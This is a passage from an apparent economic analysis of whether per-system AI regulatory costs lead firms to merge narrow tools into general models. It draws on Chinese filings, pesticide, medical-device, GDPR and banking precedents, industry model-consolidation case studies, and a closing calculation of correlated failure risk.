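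Provinces also differ in their mix of routes. Beijing now has 352 registrations, and it had 325 filings in late October, according to Qianlong's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, had 266 filings by 24 November, according to Yicai's *Guangdong Adds 36 Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), but Yicai had reported only 47 registrations there in April. Guangdong may have registered many more since, but it would need several times that number to match Beijing's mix. Shanghai's total was 211 by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

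The CAC defines the two routes nationally, so a difference in cost between them doesn't easily explain such variation. Local offices' practices and the kind of company based in each place probably matter. A researcher with waiting times for each province could test the effect of local practices by checking whether more firms choose registration where full filings take longest.

### Why so many firms still file a model

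Open-weight models have made it cheap for a company to have its own model. Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, surveyed 700 technology managers for its *China GenAI Market Insights* (2025), which describes the freedom to train a model further on a company's own data as the main advantage of open models. This further training usually leads to a full filing, so a company that does it presumably expects the better product to be worth more than the extra approval work.

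A filing can also cover later versions of a model. Qian found that the records list model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Companies are supposed to reassess their models after major updates, but most updates don't appear in the records. If a firm files once and then improves its model for three years, the compliance cost per version is small.

Dozens of cities also pay firms to file, offering one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, according to Qian. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For some firms the reward may exceed the cost of the review, which would make filing the cheaper route despite its heavier requirements. Other subsidies don't favour either route. The vouchers announced by Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2026)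 help companies pay either to call another firm's model or to install a private copy of it.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* suggests that companies are also motivated by fear of losing their competitive advantage if a rival controls the technology their products are built on. Of 3,739 official records of generative tools in April 2025, 971 had "large model" in their name or description. Trivium suspects that most of these are lightly fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

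Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 of the 3,739 records, with separate entries for tools that write up meetings, generate dance videos and help restaurants that sell on its delivery platform. Most of the records are algorithm filings, which companies make for individual services. The work of filing each algorithm had evidently not led Alibaba to combine its tools, although different subsidiaries run many of them and would have had other reasons to keep them separate.

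Many of the apps that take the lighter route are also narrow. Sabio's examples from May and June 2026 include a fund manager's financial assistant, an insurer's helper, a city hotline's agent and an app from a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine. Their owners have apparently built specialised products on models that can do far more. Where the Chinese rules encourage general-purpose models, they don't seem to make the products broader.

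### Which models the registered apps call

The best measure of supplier concentration would be a list of the filed model behind each registered app. The information should exist, because the CAC requires every live app to display its model's name and number prominently or on its product page. But the official fields that Trivium lists, such as the tool's name, owner, province and approval date, do not include the underlying model. Compiling the list would require looking up all 955 products individually, and no one appears to have published one.

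The nearest substitute is Frost & Sullivan's estimate of how much Chinese companies use each model. *China's Enterprise Market for Large Models Booms* (Xia, 2025) reports that Alibaba's models handled 17.7 per cent of the daily volume in the first half of 2025, ByteDance's 14.1 per cent and DeepSeek's 10.3 per cent. Together, the three suppliers handled 42 per cent of that volume, and none dominated. These shares measure text processed rather than the number of products, so one heavy user can outweigh hundreds of small apps. They also include internal uses that need no approval, and they are more than a year old.

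Counting filed models would make the market look less concentrated than it is. If Trivium is right about the copies, hundreds of companies with their own filings depend on a few developers for the weights. These companies are less exposed than those that call a model over the internet, because the developer can't withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. But most would still depend on the same few developers for the next version.

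Registrations can mislead in the opposite direction, because a registered app doesn't have to use an outside supplier's model. Tencent Music registered a singing and songwriting app in the spring of 2026, and its parent company, Tencent, has had a filed model, Hunyuan, for years. If the app uses Hunyuan, Tencent is reusing its own model rather than buying access to another company's.

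## What happened in other industries with per-product rules

Neither the FDA's list of AI devices nor China's registers record how many tasks each product performs, so we can't tell from them whether a per-system cost made products broader. Firms in some other industries have faced such costs for much longer, and economists have studied several of these industries. American pesticide makers register each new chemical. European makers of medical devices need certificates for their products, and websites with European visitors have to account for each outside company that handles those visitors' data. In 2011, regulators told American banks to validate each of their models.

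### Pesticides

In 1972 Congress greatly increased the safety data that a company needs to register a pesticide. To register a new active ingredient (the chemical that kills the weed, insect or fungus), a company may have to run up to 70 kinds of test, including studies of cancer, birth defects and harm to wildlife. If the chemical is the "system", most of this testing is a per-system cost, S, because a chemical's effect on a laboratory rat doesn't depend on which crop farmers spray. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limits the residue on food, and the data for those limits are a per-use cost, U, because different crops need separate data.

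Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, in *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1998), studied registrations by the twenty largest firms from 1972 to 1991. Between 1970 and 1989, health and environmental tests rose from 14 to 47 per cent of pesticide research spending, and the time to develop a product rose from seven years to eleven.

| New pesticides | 1972–76 | 1985–89 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
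| Chemicals registered | 46 | 30 | −35% |
| Registrations for vegetables and other minor crops | 62 | 15 | −76% |
| Registrations for corn and other major crops | – | – | Almost none |
| Chemicals with chronic effects on health | 6 | 1 | −83% |

To separate the effect of regulation from other causes, the two economists related each firm's yearly pesticide registrations to its research spending, its market share and an index of required testing costs based on EPA estimates. A 10 per cent rise in the index was associated with about 20 per cent fewer new pesticides. They also tried two other measures of regulation, the share of research budgets spent on testing and the number of staff in the EPA's pesticide office. A 10 per cent rise in these was associated with 15 and 16 per cent fewer new pesticides, respectively.

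These effects are surprisingly large. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, the number of products is inversely proportional to the set-up cost. If testing is 47 per cent of the cost of developing a pesticide, a 10 per cent rise in testing costs should remove about 4.5 per cent of new products, not 20. Part of the gap may arise because some chemicals fail the tests, and more fail when the standard rises. The index also mostly rose over time, so it may have picked up other trends, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries. When Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo split the period in two, they found a similar effect in 1972–81 but no significant one in 1982–91. I would not rely on the 20 per cent figure, but some negative effect is plausible.

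The fall in minor-crop registrations is more directly relevant to narrow products. A chemical for corn can earn back its testing costs over a huge acreage, while one for lettuce may never do so. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1995), concluded that regulation discourages firms from developing pesticides for minor crops, though the 1998 article describes its own results on this point as preliminary. Of the four responses to a per-system cost, this is withdrawal, mostly in the form of products that firms never launched. Firms withdrew first from the products with the fewest customers, as the fixed-cost model predicts.

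The counts are also weak evidence that each new pesticide came to cover more major crops and fewer minor ones. In 1972–76 there were more minor-crop registrations than new chemicals, so a chemical presumably counted once for each crop. If so, the average new chemical covered 1.3 minor crops in the 1970s and 0.5 in the late 1980s. Registrations for major crops barely changed while the number of new chemicals fell by a third, so each one covered about 50 per cent more major crops on average. These averages are calculated only from totals and probably miss crops that firms added to a label later. An AI developer that did the same would merge its hiring and credit tools and drop an exam scorer for a minority language.

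Some critics of pesticide regulation expected its high costs to push firms towards wide-spectrum chemicals, which kill many kinds of pest and tend to do more damage to the environment. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite a 1977 book by Greene, Hartley and West that made this prediction. It closely resembles the worry that AI rules will lead developers to replace narrow tools with general ones that are harder to contain.

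The prediction about toxicity was wrong. A 10 per cent rise in testing costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, was associated with a 5 per cent increase in the number of new pesticides that the economists classed as less toxic. The 1995 version estimated the cost at about $29 million in industry testing for each new pesticide whose toxicity changed. Neither figure shows whether new pesticides killed a wider range of pests, because a pesticide can kill many pests and still be mild to people and fish. The pesticide result also offers little reassurance about AI rules that consist mainly of paperwork, because the tests screened out toxic chemicals directly, while a duty to write a technical file for each AI system does not screen out broad systems.

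### Fewer pesticide firms, but not a more concentrated market

Between 1972 and 1989, the number of firms developing pesticides fell from 33 to 19, according to Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo (1994) in *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice*. Ten of the 16 small firms disappeared, compared with four of the 17 large ones. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo estimated that every 3 per cent rise in regulatory costs drove out one small firm, but the estimate is rough because it comes from 18 yearly observations and a model with five explanatory variables.

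Many of the firms that left sold their pesticide businesses to larger companies. Shell sold to DuPont, and Union Carbide sold to Rhône-Poulenc. Yet the four largest firms' market share fell from 49.6 per cent in 1972 to 37.2 per cent in 1982, then recovered to 48.3 per cent in 1989. Foreign-owned companies' share rose from 18 to 43 per cent, partly because they bought American firms. Many foreign-owned companies already had pesticides developed for other countries, so they could spread their research costs over more sales.

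These purchases, such as DuPont's of Shell's chemicals, combined companies but left their products separate. The pattern fits economies of scope, where a firm gains by owning many separate products. Consolidation continued long afterwards. By 2017, six global firms dominated private research in farm chemicals and seeds, and proposed mergers would have left four, according to MacDonald (2017), in *Mergers and Competition in Seed and Agricultural Chemical Markets*. Those deals joined seed businesses with chemical ones, so registration costs were at most one motive among several.

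### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, required the makers of many devices already on sale to obtain new certificates, often with more clinical evidence. A certificate can cover a group of similar devices, but a manufacturer with a varied catalogue still had to repeat the work many times.

Much of the evidence on what manufacturers did comes from surveys of the manufacturers themselves, one by their trade association, MedTech Europe, and another by the German chambers of commerce and two industry groups. In both, companies reported that they were withdrawing products or planning to. Companies that wanted a softer law had the most reason to reply, and a planned withdrawal may never happen. Still, the EU legislature took the risk of shortages seriously enough to extend the deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk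 devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The extension also makes the regulation's effect harder to measure, because manufacturers can keep selling many old devices until then.

The European Commission has also funded a monitoring study, led by Austria's public health institute, that surveys notified bodies about how many applications they have received and certificates they have issued. These counts depend less on manufacturers' opinions, but they don't show how manufacturers responded to the rules. If a device has no certificate, its maker may have withdrawn it, merged its product line into another, or still be waiting for review.

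Medical device makers often find it physically impossible to combine product lines. A catheter small enough for a newborn's heart, for example, cannot replace one designed for an adult. "Orphan" devices, which serve few patients, are the counterpart of minor crops. In 2024 an EU advisory group issued guidance that lets these devices reach the market with less clinical evidence at first.

### One supplier instead of six

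The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Companies have to repeat some of the compliance work for each supplier, although the law does not regulate products one by one. Websites use outside vendors for tasks such as selling advertising, counting visitors and hosting videos, and many of these vendors receive personal data. A site that relies on its visitors' consent has to tell them which companies will process their data and for what purposes.

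Suppose a news site uses six vendors for six jobs. For each one it has to check a contract, add a name to the consent notice and accept some risk that the vendor will break the law. If this costs R per vendor, the site pays 6R. Switching to a single supplier that does all six jobs under one contract would save 5R, even if each specialist was slightly better at its own job. The site would still have to list the same purposes, so it would save nothing there. A per-vendor obligation therefore favours the supplier with the widest range, although the site itself has not merged any products.

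For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) opened the homepages of more than 27,000 popular websites with a browser that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors each page contacted. They ran the first scan in the two days before the deadline and 13 more by early December.

One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Advertising vendors fell by 24 per cent. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of all the market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole rise, and without them the index fell from 46 to 43. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

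Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 per cent, and Facebook's reach fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent. Their market shares rose only because other vendors lost more. In the first weeks, websites were mainly dropping suppliers rather than moving six jobs to one supplier as in the example.

The evidence on the cost R is mixed. Sites kept using Google and Facebook even though neither had joined the advertising industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent choices, which meant the extra work of sending each a separate signal. Concentration rose by 25 points both at sites with consent tools and at sites without them, so the length of consent notices doesn't explain the increase either. However, Google had brought several advertising vendors under its own contracts, which is the kind of saving that R describes. Johnson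 and colleagues suggest that sites may have preferred large vendors because they had better products or seemed legally safer, but their data cannot separate these reasons.

Sites with few European visitors cut the most vendors, about twice as many as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. This is perhaps because the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site that earned little in Europe risked almost as large a fine as one that earned everything there. As with minor crops, a fixed burden had the largest effect where there was the least revenue to cover it.

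By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their old levels. Advertising was the main exception, with 6 per cent fewer vendors per site and 6 per cent more concentration. The study had no control group, because the law also affected how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. Vendor use had grown by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting reduction. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and some websites may have added vendors back once they saw little enforcement.

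### Missing apps

A mobile app is more like an AI tool than a pesticide is, because a developer can add functions to it. Some GDPR compliance costs recur with each app, since a developer may have to rewrite the privacy information for each one, while others, such as the cost of appointing a data protection officer, apply to the firm as a whole.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the entry of new ones by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the missing apps included some that users would have valued. Average use per new app rose, as a fixed-cost model predicts when fewer products share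 the same customers.

*Response* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022), a reply published the same month, gave another explanation for the exits. Google had begun removing outdated and poor-quality apps from its store, including some without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the deadline. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, showed no comparable drop. Its total fell by about 8 per cent before the GDPR took effect and about 10 per cent over the following quarters. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out changes in Google's policies because of their timing, but Kollnig and Binns argue that they overlooked this one.

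The objection is strong, because if the GDPR had made a third of apps unviable, some sign of it should have appeared on iPhones. Better screening by Google could also explain part of the fall in entry. It would also raise average use per app by keeping out copies that nobody wanted.

Google's purge does not explain what 650 German app developers told Janßen and colleagues in an October 2019 survey. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, and it measured the share of developers who removed an app, not the share of apps removed. It supports the view that the GDPR caused withdrawals, but not the estimate of a third. The study's main findings do not cover whether the surviving apps took on the functions of the missing ones.

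### What banks count as a model

In 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to keep an inventory of their models, such as formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay, and to have people independent of the developers validate them. Each model therefore brought its own compliance cost.

The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and it is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

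The compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026) reports that the agencies also narrowed the definition of "model". If so, a bank's inventory could shrink in 2026 without the bank retiring or combining anything. Even if the definition stays the same, a bank that feeds three scoring formulas into one lending decision could list three models or one, and a spreadsheet that it classes as a simple calculation needs no entry. A researcher who counted inventory entries could easily mistake this kind of redescription for merging.

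The new guidance may also favour general-purpose models, at least for a while. It covers ordinary AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a bank replaced ten small classifiers that sort customer complaints with one large language model, it would avoid all ten validations under the guidance, rather than the nine it would avoid if the language model were covered. Other banking rules still apply, and RiskTemplate tells banks to prepare for separate guidance on AI, which could end this advantage.

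### Why merging is harder to find

Withdrawal and supplier concentration are better documented than merging in these industries, partly because they are easier to measure. The table shows what can be learned from each kind of record.

| Case | What recurs with the cost | Best-documented response | Evidence of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Each active ingredient | Fewer new products, especially for minor crops | Indirect, from major crops per chemical |
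| Medical devices | Each device or group of devices | Withdrawals reported by manufacturers | Certificates cannot distinguish it from withdrawal |
| Websites | Each vendor | Vendors dropped, with the largest kept most often | Jobs moved between vendors not measured |
| Apps | Each app, in part | Fewer apps, by a disputed amount | Functions per app not measured |
| Bank models | Each inventory entry | A narrower definition of "model" | Inventory counts cannot show it |

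Researchers can tell from a register that a product has disappeared, and they can measure concentration from market shares, but to detect merging they need to know what each product did before and after the rule. The studies of websites and apps lacked that information, so they are weak evidence that merging did not happen.

Software also differs from chemicals in how much it costs to combine products. The earlier break-even condition, (n − 1)S > g(n), covered only compliance. If T(n) is the net technical cost of turning n products into one, including any loss of quality, merging pays when:

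(n − 1)S > g(n) + T(n)

For pesticides, T(n) is usually prohibitive. A chemist cannot add a weedkiller's effect to an insecticide by changing part of the molecule, so even a very high S mostly leads firms to drop products rather than merge them. For AI tools, T(n) can be small, because a general-purpose model may already be able to score exams and sort job applications. It can even be negative if one assistant costs less to maintain than ten tools. A per-system cost would therefore probably lead to more merging in software than the pesticide record suggests.

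But compliance costs also matter less when T(n) is very low. If T(10) is negative and the extra assessment cost is zero, our firm would merge its tools even without regulation. Compliance costs change the decision only if the technical cost of merging is between zero and the compliance saving. In the earlier BSI example, with no extra assessment cost, that saving was €78,408, so the range is narrow for a decision about ten products.

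Withdrawing a product may also have a different effect in software than in pesticides. A lettuce grower who loses a pesticide needs another product registered for lettuce, but a school that loses its exam scorer can turn to a general assistant its teachers already use, whether or not anyone has assessed that assistant for grading. A per-system cost could therefore move users to general-purpose models by removing the narrow alternatives, even if no developer merged any tools.

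## Reasons to merge or specialise other than compliance

If the technical cost of merging, T(n), is often negative for software, firms should be merging models even where the law imposes no compliance cost per model. Advertising and recommendation are a good test of this, because large platforms can launch a new AI model to choose the posts, films and ads each person sees without a conformity assessment or an FDA submission.

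The comparison isn't perfect. Privacy law restricts the data these firms can pool, so the field is lightly regulated rather than unregulated. The firms are also merging models, not products. People use the same Facebook app whether one model or fifty rank the ads.

### Advertising models at Meta

Ad platforms traditionally train a separate model for each combination of a place where ads appear, such as Facebook Stories, and a goal, such as predicting clicks or purchases. A large platform has thousands of such combinations. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta sorted many of them into groups and trained one model for each group.

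Meta's main revenue measures were 10 per cent higher than with the earlier separate models, its measure of ad quality was 11.5 per cent higher, and purchases and similar actions were up to 6 per cent higher. Luo and colleagues attribute 36 per cent of the revenue gain, or about 3.6 of the 10 points, to grouping tasks together, and the rest to other improvements to the data and model design. Meta also saved 20 per cent of its computing capacity, entirely by running fewer models and sharing computation between tasks.

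The engineers had two main reasons to merge the models. First, they did not have the resources to enlarge thousands of models, so they had been improving only the most valuable ones. Second, each model learned only from its own data, even though largely the same people see video ads and news ads. Purchases are rare, so a model that predicts them for one part of the platform has few examples to learn from.

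One of their tests directly shows the technical cost of merging. The team combined two models that predicted clicks in different parts of the platform. When they only pooled the data, prediction error fell by 0.36 per cent in one part but rose by 0.15 per cent in the other, because the two tasks interfered. When they also changed the training objective to keep predictions consistent across both parts, error fell by 0.46 and 0.13 per cent. These gains are useful to Meta, which treats 0.01 per cent as significant. The merged model also needed about a third less computation than the two it replaced. T(2) was therefore negative here, but only after engineers had dealt with the interference.

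Meta is still merging models. It says in *2026: AI Drives Performance* that it folded Facebook Stories and other areas into its main Facebook model in late 2025. PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* reports that the company expects to merge more models in 2026 than in the previous two years combined.

Regulation may still have contributed, because a privacy rule that leaves less data for each task gives a firm a reason to pool tasks, even if the rule adds no cost per model. When Meta first described Lattice in 2023, it said it had designed the system for a market in which it received less detailed data about users. It also expected new privacy practices to increase the number of models it needed.

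### Instructions instead of retraining

*360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes a more radical version tested at LinkedIn, a language model with 150 billion parameters that handles more than 30 ranking tasks. The team built it by training an openly available model further on LinkedIn data. To set a task, an engineer describes it in words, adds a member's profile and past behaviour, and asks, for example, whether the member will apply for a certain job. To give more weight to skills and location, the engineer edits the instructions instead of training another model.

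In tests on recorded data, the model did about as well as LinkedIn's existing models or better, including on tasks it was not trained on. Its advantage was largest for members with little history on the site. Its accuracy also declined less over time, so it should need retraining less often. A small team built it in nine months, while teams at least as large had spent years on the dedicated model for each task.

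These results come from a model that was not yet in production, and tests on recorded data don't show whether a model this large is fast and cheap enough for live use. Compliance is also harder to rule out as a motive for LinkedIn than for Meta, because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes targeted job advertising. But the team used data from outside the EU, and it gives the labour of maintaining so many models as its reason for merging them.

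### When a specialist still does better

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, compared a merged model with specialists more directly. According to *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), its engineers fine-tuned one model on both search and recommendation, and two others on one task each, for the same number of training steps. The recommendation specialist scored 1.7 per cent higher than the merged model on recall, the share of relevant products that appear among its top 50 suggestions. However, it became worse at search. The search specialist had no detectable advantage at search and was much worse at recommendation.

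The 1.7 per cent, which the engineers call a "unification tax", is small and affects only one of the two tasks. All three models started from a version that had learned both tasks, so the specialists had benefited from shared learning too.

The benefit of merging models also depends on how a firm does it. Pinterest needed one model for both retrieval, which picks candidates from a huge collection, and ranking, which puts them in order. In *UniPinRec* (2026), a model trained on both jobs together outperformed a strong retrieval model that engineers had later adapted for ranking. The adapted model kept the item representations it had learned for retrieval and could not tune them for ranking. A firm with ten finished tools may therefore have to train a new model to get the full benefit of merging, which would make T(n) higher for that firm than for one starting from nothing.

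### Why large firms still run hundreds of models

By 2025 Instagram was running more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025). It has models for ranking comments, notifications and tagging suggestions as well as the main feed. The total is far larger than the number of distinct jobs because each area uses several models in sequence and the count includes the many variants that engineers are always testing.

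Instagram's engineers lost track of what all these models did, and launching a new one took days. In effect, the company faced a per-system cost, S, though no regulator imposed it. It responded mainly by making each model easier to manage. It built a central register, automated the launches and set a common standard for prediction quality. Launches then took hours, and the number per week rose from a few to more than ten.

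Meta's advertising engineers have merged some models, but they also build hundreds of separate ones from six shared templates. Liu, Landy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* that the company cannot combine all its ad models because they have different speed requirements, run on different chips and are subject to restrictions on where data may go. The template-built models predict 0.77 per cent better on average than the individually designed ones they replaced.

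Liu and colleagues also report that templates cut engineering time per model by 92 per cent. That figure is based on self-reported time and excludes the work of building the templates. In deployment records, engineers with templates completed ten model updates per half-year cycle, against two in a control group, which implies a cut of about 80 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, a firm can keep its models separate and still get much of the maintenance saving that usually justifies merging them.

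Running costs also favour small models. Meta (2026) describes an "inference trilemma", in which a more complex model needs more computing power but still has to respond quickly and cheaply for billions of people. One solution is to transfer what a large model has learned to smaller, faster ones. In Lattice, these smaller models then choose the ads. Meta (2025) describes a similar transfer from another large model, GEM, to models across the company's ad system.

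Netflix also combines sharing with specialisation. *Joint Modeling of Search and Recommendations Via an Unified Contextual Recommender (UniCoRn)* (Bhattacharya, Ostuni and Lamkhede, 2024) describes a single model for search and recommendation. But the company's common platform hosts more than 300 models, according to its engineers Shah and Yang (2026). Many can draw on the same foundation models. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) explains that these foundation models convert films, games and member profiles into lists of numbers, which Netflix stores centrally for other models to use.

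Without approval costs, large firms merge many of their models but don't come close to using just one. They combine tasks that share users and data, and separate tasks that conflict or have different technical limits. This resembles the earlier case where each pair of purposes needs its own check and several medium-sized systems cost the least.

### Small models inside larger products

In 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued for specialisation in a position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. An AI agent completes a task in many steps, most of them narrow and repetitive, such as putting a command into the right format. A small model can do these steps more cheaply, and the agent can use a large model only for the steps that need broad reasoning.

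The main economic objection to small specialised models is that large models are cheaper to share. A supplier with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy all day, while a firm with ten small models must keep each one available and up to date. Small models are therefore most attractive for jobs that run constantly. An exam scorer that schools use for two weeks a year is probably cheaper to run on a supplier's large model.

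A per-system cost does little to discourage small models, because an assistant built from ten of them can count as one system. Our firm could therefore pay S once for a broad product without using a general-purpose model. China's rules are less favourable to this design, since a fine-tuned model will most likely need a full filing.

Specialised models are common. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Some may have no users, so the count doesn't measure what firms run. All the derivatives come from one company's models, so developers can specialise heavily and still depend on a single supplier.

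Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why that dependence lasts. A company that adapts a model learns its strengths and typical failures, which makes the same model family cheaper to adapt next time. If this knowledge doesn't help much with a rival's model, switching becomes expensive. The model's developer may even charge a low price at first so that customers gain the experience that makes them stay. If our firm has ten tools on one model family, it has a good reason to put the eleventh there too, whatever the law requires. A researcher who saw many firms settle on one supplier after a new rule could easily mistake an effect of experience or pricing for an effect of the rule.

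### Merging before December 2027

A firm that merges its tools before the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 may be preparing for future compliance costs, since a product can take years to build and sell. But Meta described Lattice, which merged ad models, in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and most ad models fall outside the Act's high-risk list. Comparing the number of mergers before and after 2027 would probably make the Act look responsible for a trend that began without it.

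The exemption for systems already on sale also gives a firm that plans to merge its tools anyway a reason to launch the merged product by November 2027 or, if it misses that date, to leave the old tools alone. Mergers could rise in 2027 and fall in 2028 just because firms rushed to qualify for the exemption, so neither change would be evidence that firms were merging to save on technical files.

A better test would compare high-risk tools, such as exam scorers, with unregulated ones, such as meeting schedulers, inside and outside the EU. If compliance costs matter, merging should increase most among high-risk tools sold in the EU, and the difference should last beyond the rush.

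The July 2026 postponement allows an earlier test. If firms had been merging tools because they expected the duties to apply in August 2026, they should have slowed their merging of high-risk tools after the postponement, relative to their merging of other tools. The effect may be hard to find, because some firms probably expected the postponement and changed their plans before it became law.

### Cheaper tools and cheaper compliance

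Coding agents make narrow tools cheaper to build, so the fixed cost of an assessment becomes a larger share of a tool's total cost. AI can also do some of the compliance work, which makes the assessment cheaper.

In the earlier example, developing the tool cost €170,000 and a three-day review by BSI cost €13,068. The table shows what happens if AI cuts either cost, or both, by an assumed 80 per cent. The last column uses Dixit and Stiglitz's model, in which customers' total spending stays the same.

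| Change | Development | Review | Review as share of development | Number of tools (no change = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €170,000 | €13,068 | 7.7% | 1.0 |
| Cheaper coding | €34,000 | €13,068 | 38.4% | 3.9 |
| Cheaper compliance | €170,000 | €2,614 | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| Both | €34,000 | €2,614 | 7.7% | 5.0 |

If only coding gets cheaper, compliance takes up five times as large a share of the budget, but the market supports almost four times as many narrow tools as before. With no review cost, it would support 5.4 times the original number. The review cost therefore keeps about 28 per cent of potential tools off the market, up from 7 per cent.

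Cheaper coding also makes compliance costs more likely to determine whether a firm merges its tools. Suppose merging ten tools has a net technical cost of €300,000. The €78,408 compliance saving from the earlier example is too small to justify the merger. If coding agents reduce the technical cost to €60,000, the same saving is enough. For firms that would merge anyway to reduce maintenance, cheaper coding also reduces the maintenance saving. In both cases T(n) moves closer to zero, where a modest compliance saving can change the decision. Coding agents can't remove all of T(n), however, because part of it is the quality that some tasks lose when they share a model.

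In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the legal research institute LawAI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI agents will take over much of the compliance work. They expect agents to run safety tests, write the required reports, watch for incidents and keep up with changes in the law. Companies already sell products for some of these jobs. Other costs will remain, because some tests need people to probe a system by hand and no software can shorten a waiting period set by law.

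For our firm, automation would probably reduce the per-system cost, S, more than the per-use cost, U. An agent can draft a tenth technical file from the previous nine, but someone may still need to collect essays marked by teachers to test the exam scorer. A lower S weakens the reason to merge. In the earlier example, with two days of work per system and a quarter of a day to check each pair of purposes, total work was lowest at four purposes per system. If S falls to half a day, the best number drops to two. If each pair check also takes a quarter as long, the best number stays at four, but the firm saves less work by choosing it.

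Automation could also make it cheaper to reassess a merged assistant whenever one of its functions changes, because software could repeat most of the checks overnight. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that manual checks cannot keep up with AI systems that change constantly. It proposes software with an "Inspector" that finds violations and a "Mechanic" that repairs them. The Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, including data from outside suppliers that it may be unable to verify reliably. Gathering that information would presumably take more work for a broad assistant than for a narrow tool.

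Some per-system costs will not fall however good the software becomes. The FDA charges $28,653 per submission whether a person or an agent wrote the application, and BSI's three-day minimum will stay until BSI changes its prices. If the firm's own paperwork becomes almost free, these charges will make up most of S.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators delay some rules until automation has made them cheap to follow. In their example, a rule about powerful models would take effect only once a tool could identify the covered models with error rates of at most 1 per cent, for at most $10,000 per evaluation. They acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool does. Such a price cap would limit the incentive to merge but not remove it. If a similar rule applied to our firm's ten products at the full $10,000 each, combining them into one could still save up to $90,000.

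## How merging changes the pattern of failures

Merging tools changes how they fail as well as what they cost. Suppose each of our firm's ten tools has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, through an outage or a fault that makes its results wrong. If the tools run on separate models and fail independently, the firm should expect 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 tool failures a year, or one per decade. If all ten depend on one model with the same chance of failing, the expected number is still 0.1 a year, but all ten tools fail together, once a century on average.

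If ten independent tools each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail that year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If one shared model with the same 1% chance of failure replaces them, the chance of losing all ten functions at once rises to one in a hundred.

Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same failures spread over many years. If a university's exam scorer breaks, staff can mark by hand for a while. If the tool that sorts its job applications breaks in the same week, the same staff may have to cover for both. A simple model is that harm equals N², where N is the number of tools that fail in a year. Two failures then do four times as much harm as one, and ten do a hundred times as much.

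Expected harm is the average of N², which equals the variance of N plus the square of its mean. For independent tools, the variance is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the squared mean is 0.1² = 0.01, so expected harm is 0.109. With the shared model, N is 10 in one year out of a hundred and 0 in the others, so expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, about nine times as high. To match the expected harm of the independent tools, the shared model would have to fail about once in 900 years instead of once in 100.

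The factor of nine depends on the choice of N², and other assumptions give very different answers.

| Harm from N failures in a year | Ten independent tools | One shared model | Shared model breaks even if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for any N above zero | 0.096 | 0.010 | 9.6 times as often |
| N | 0.100 | 0.100 | Equally often |
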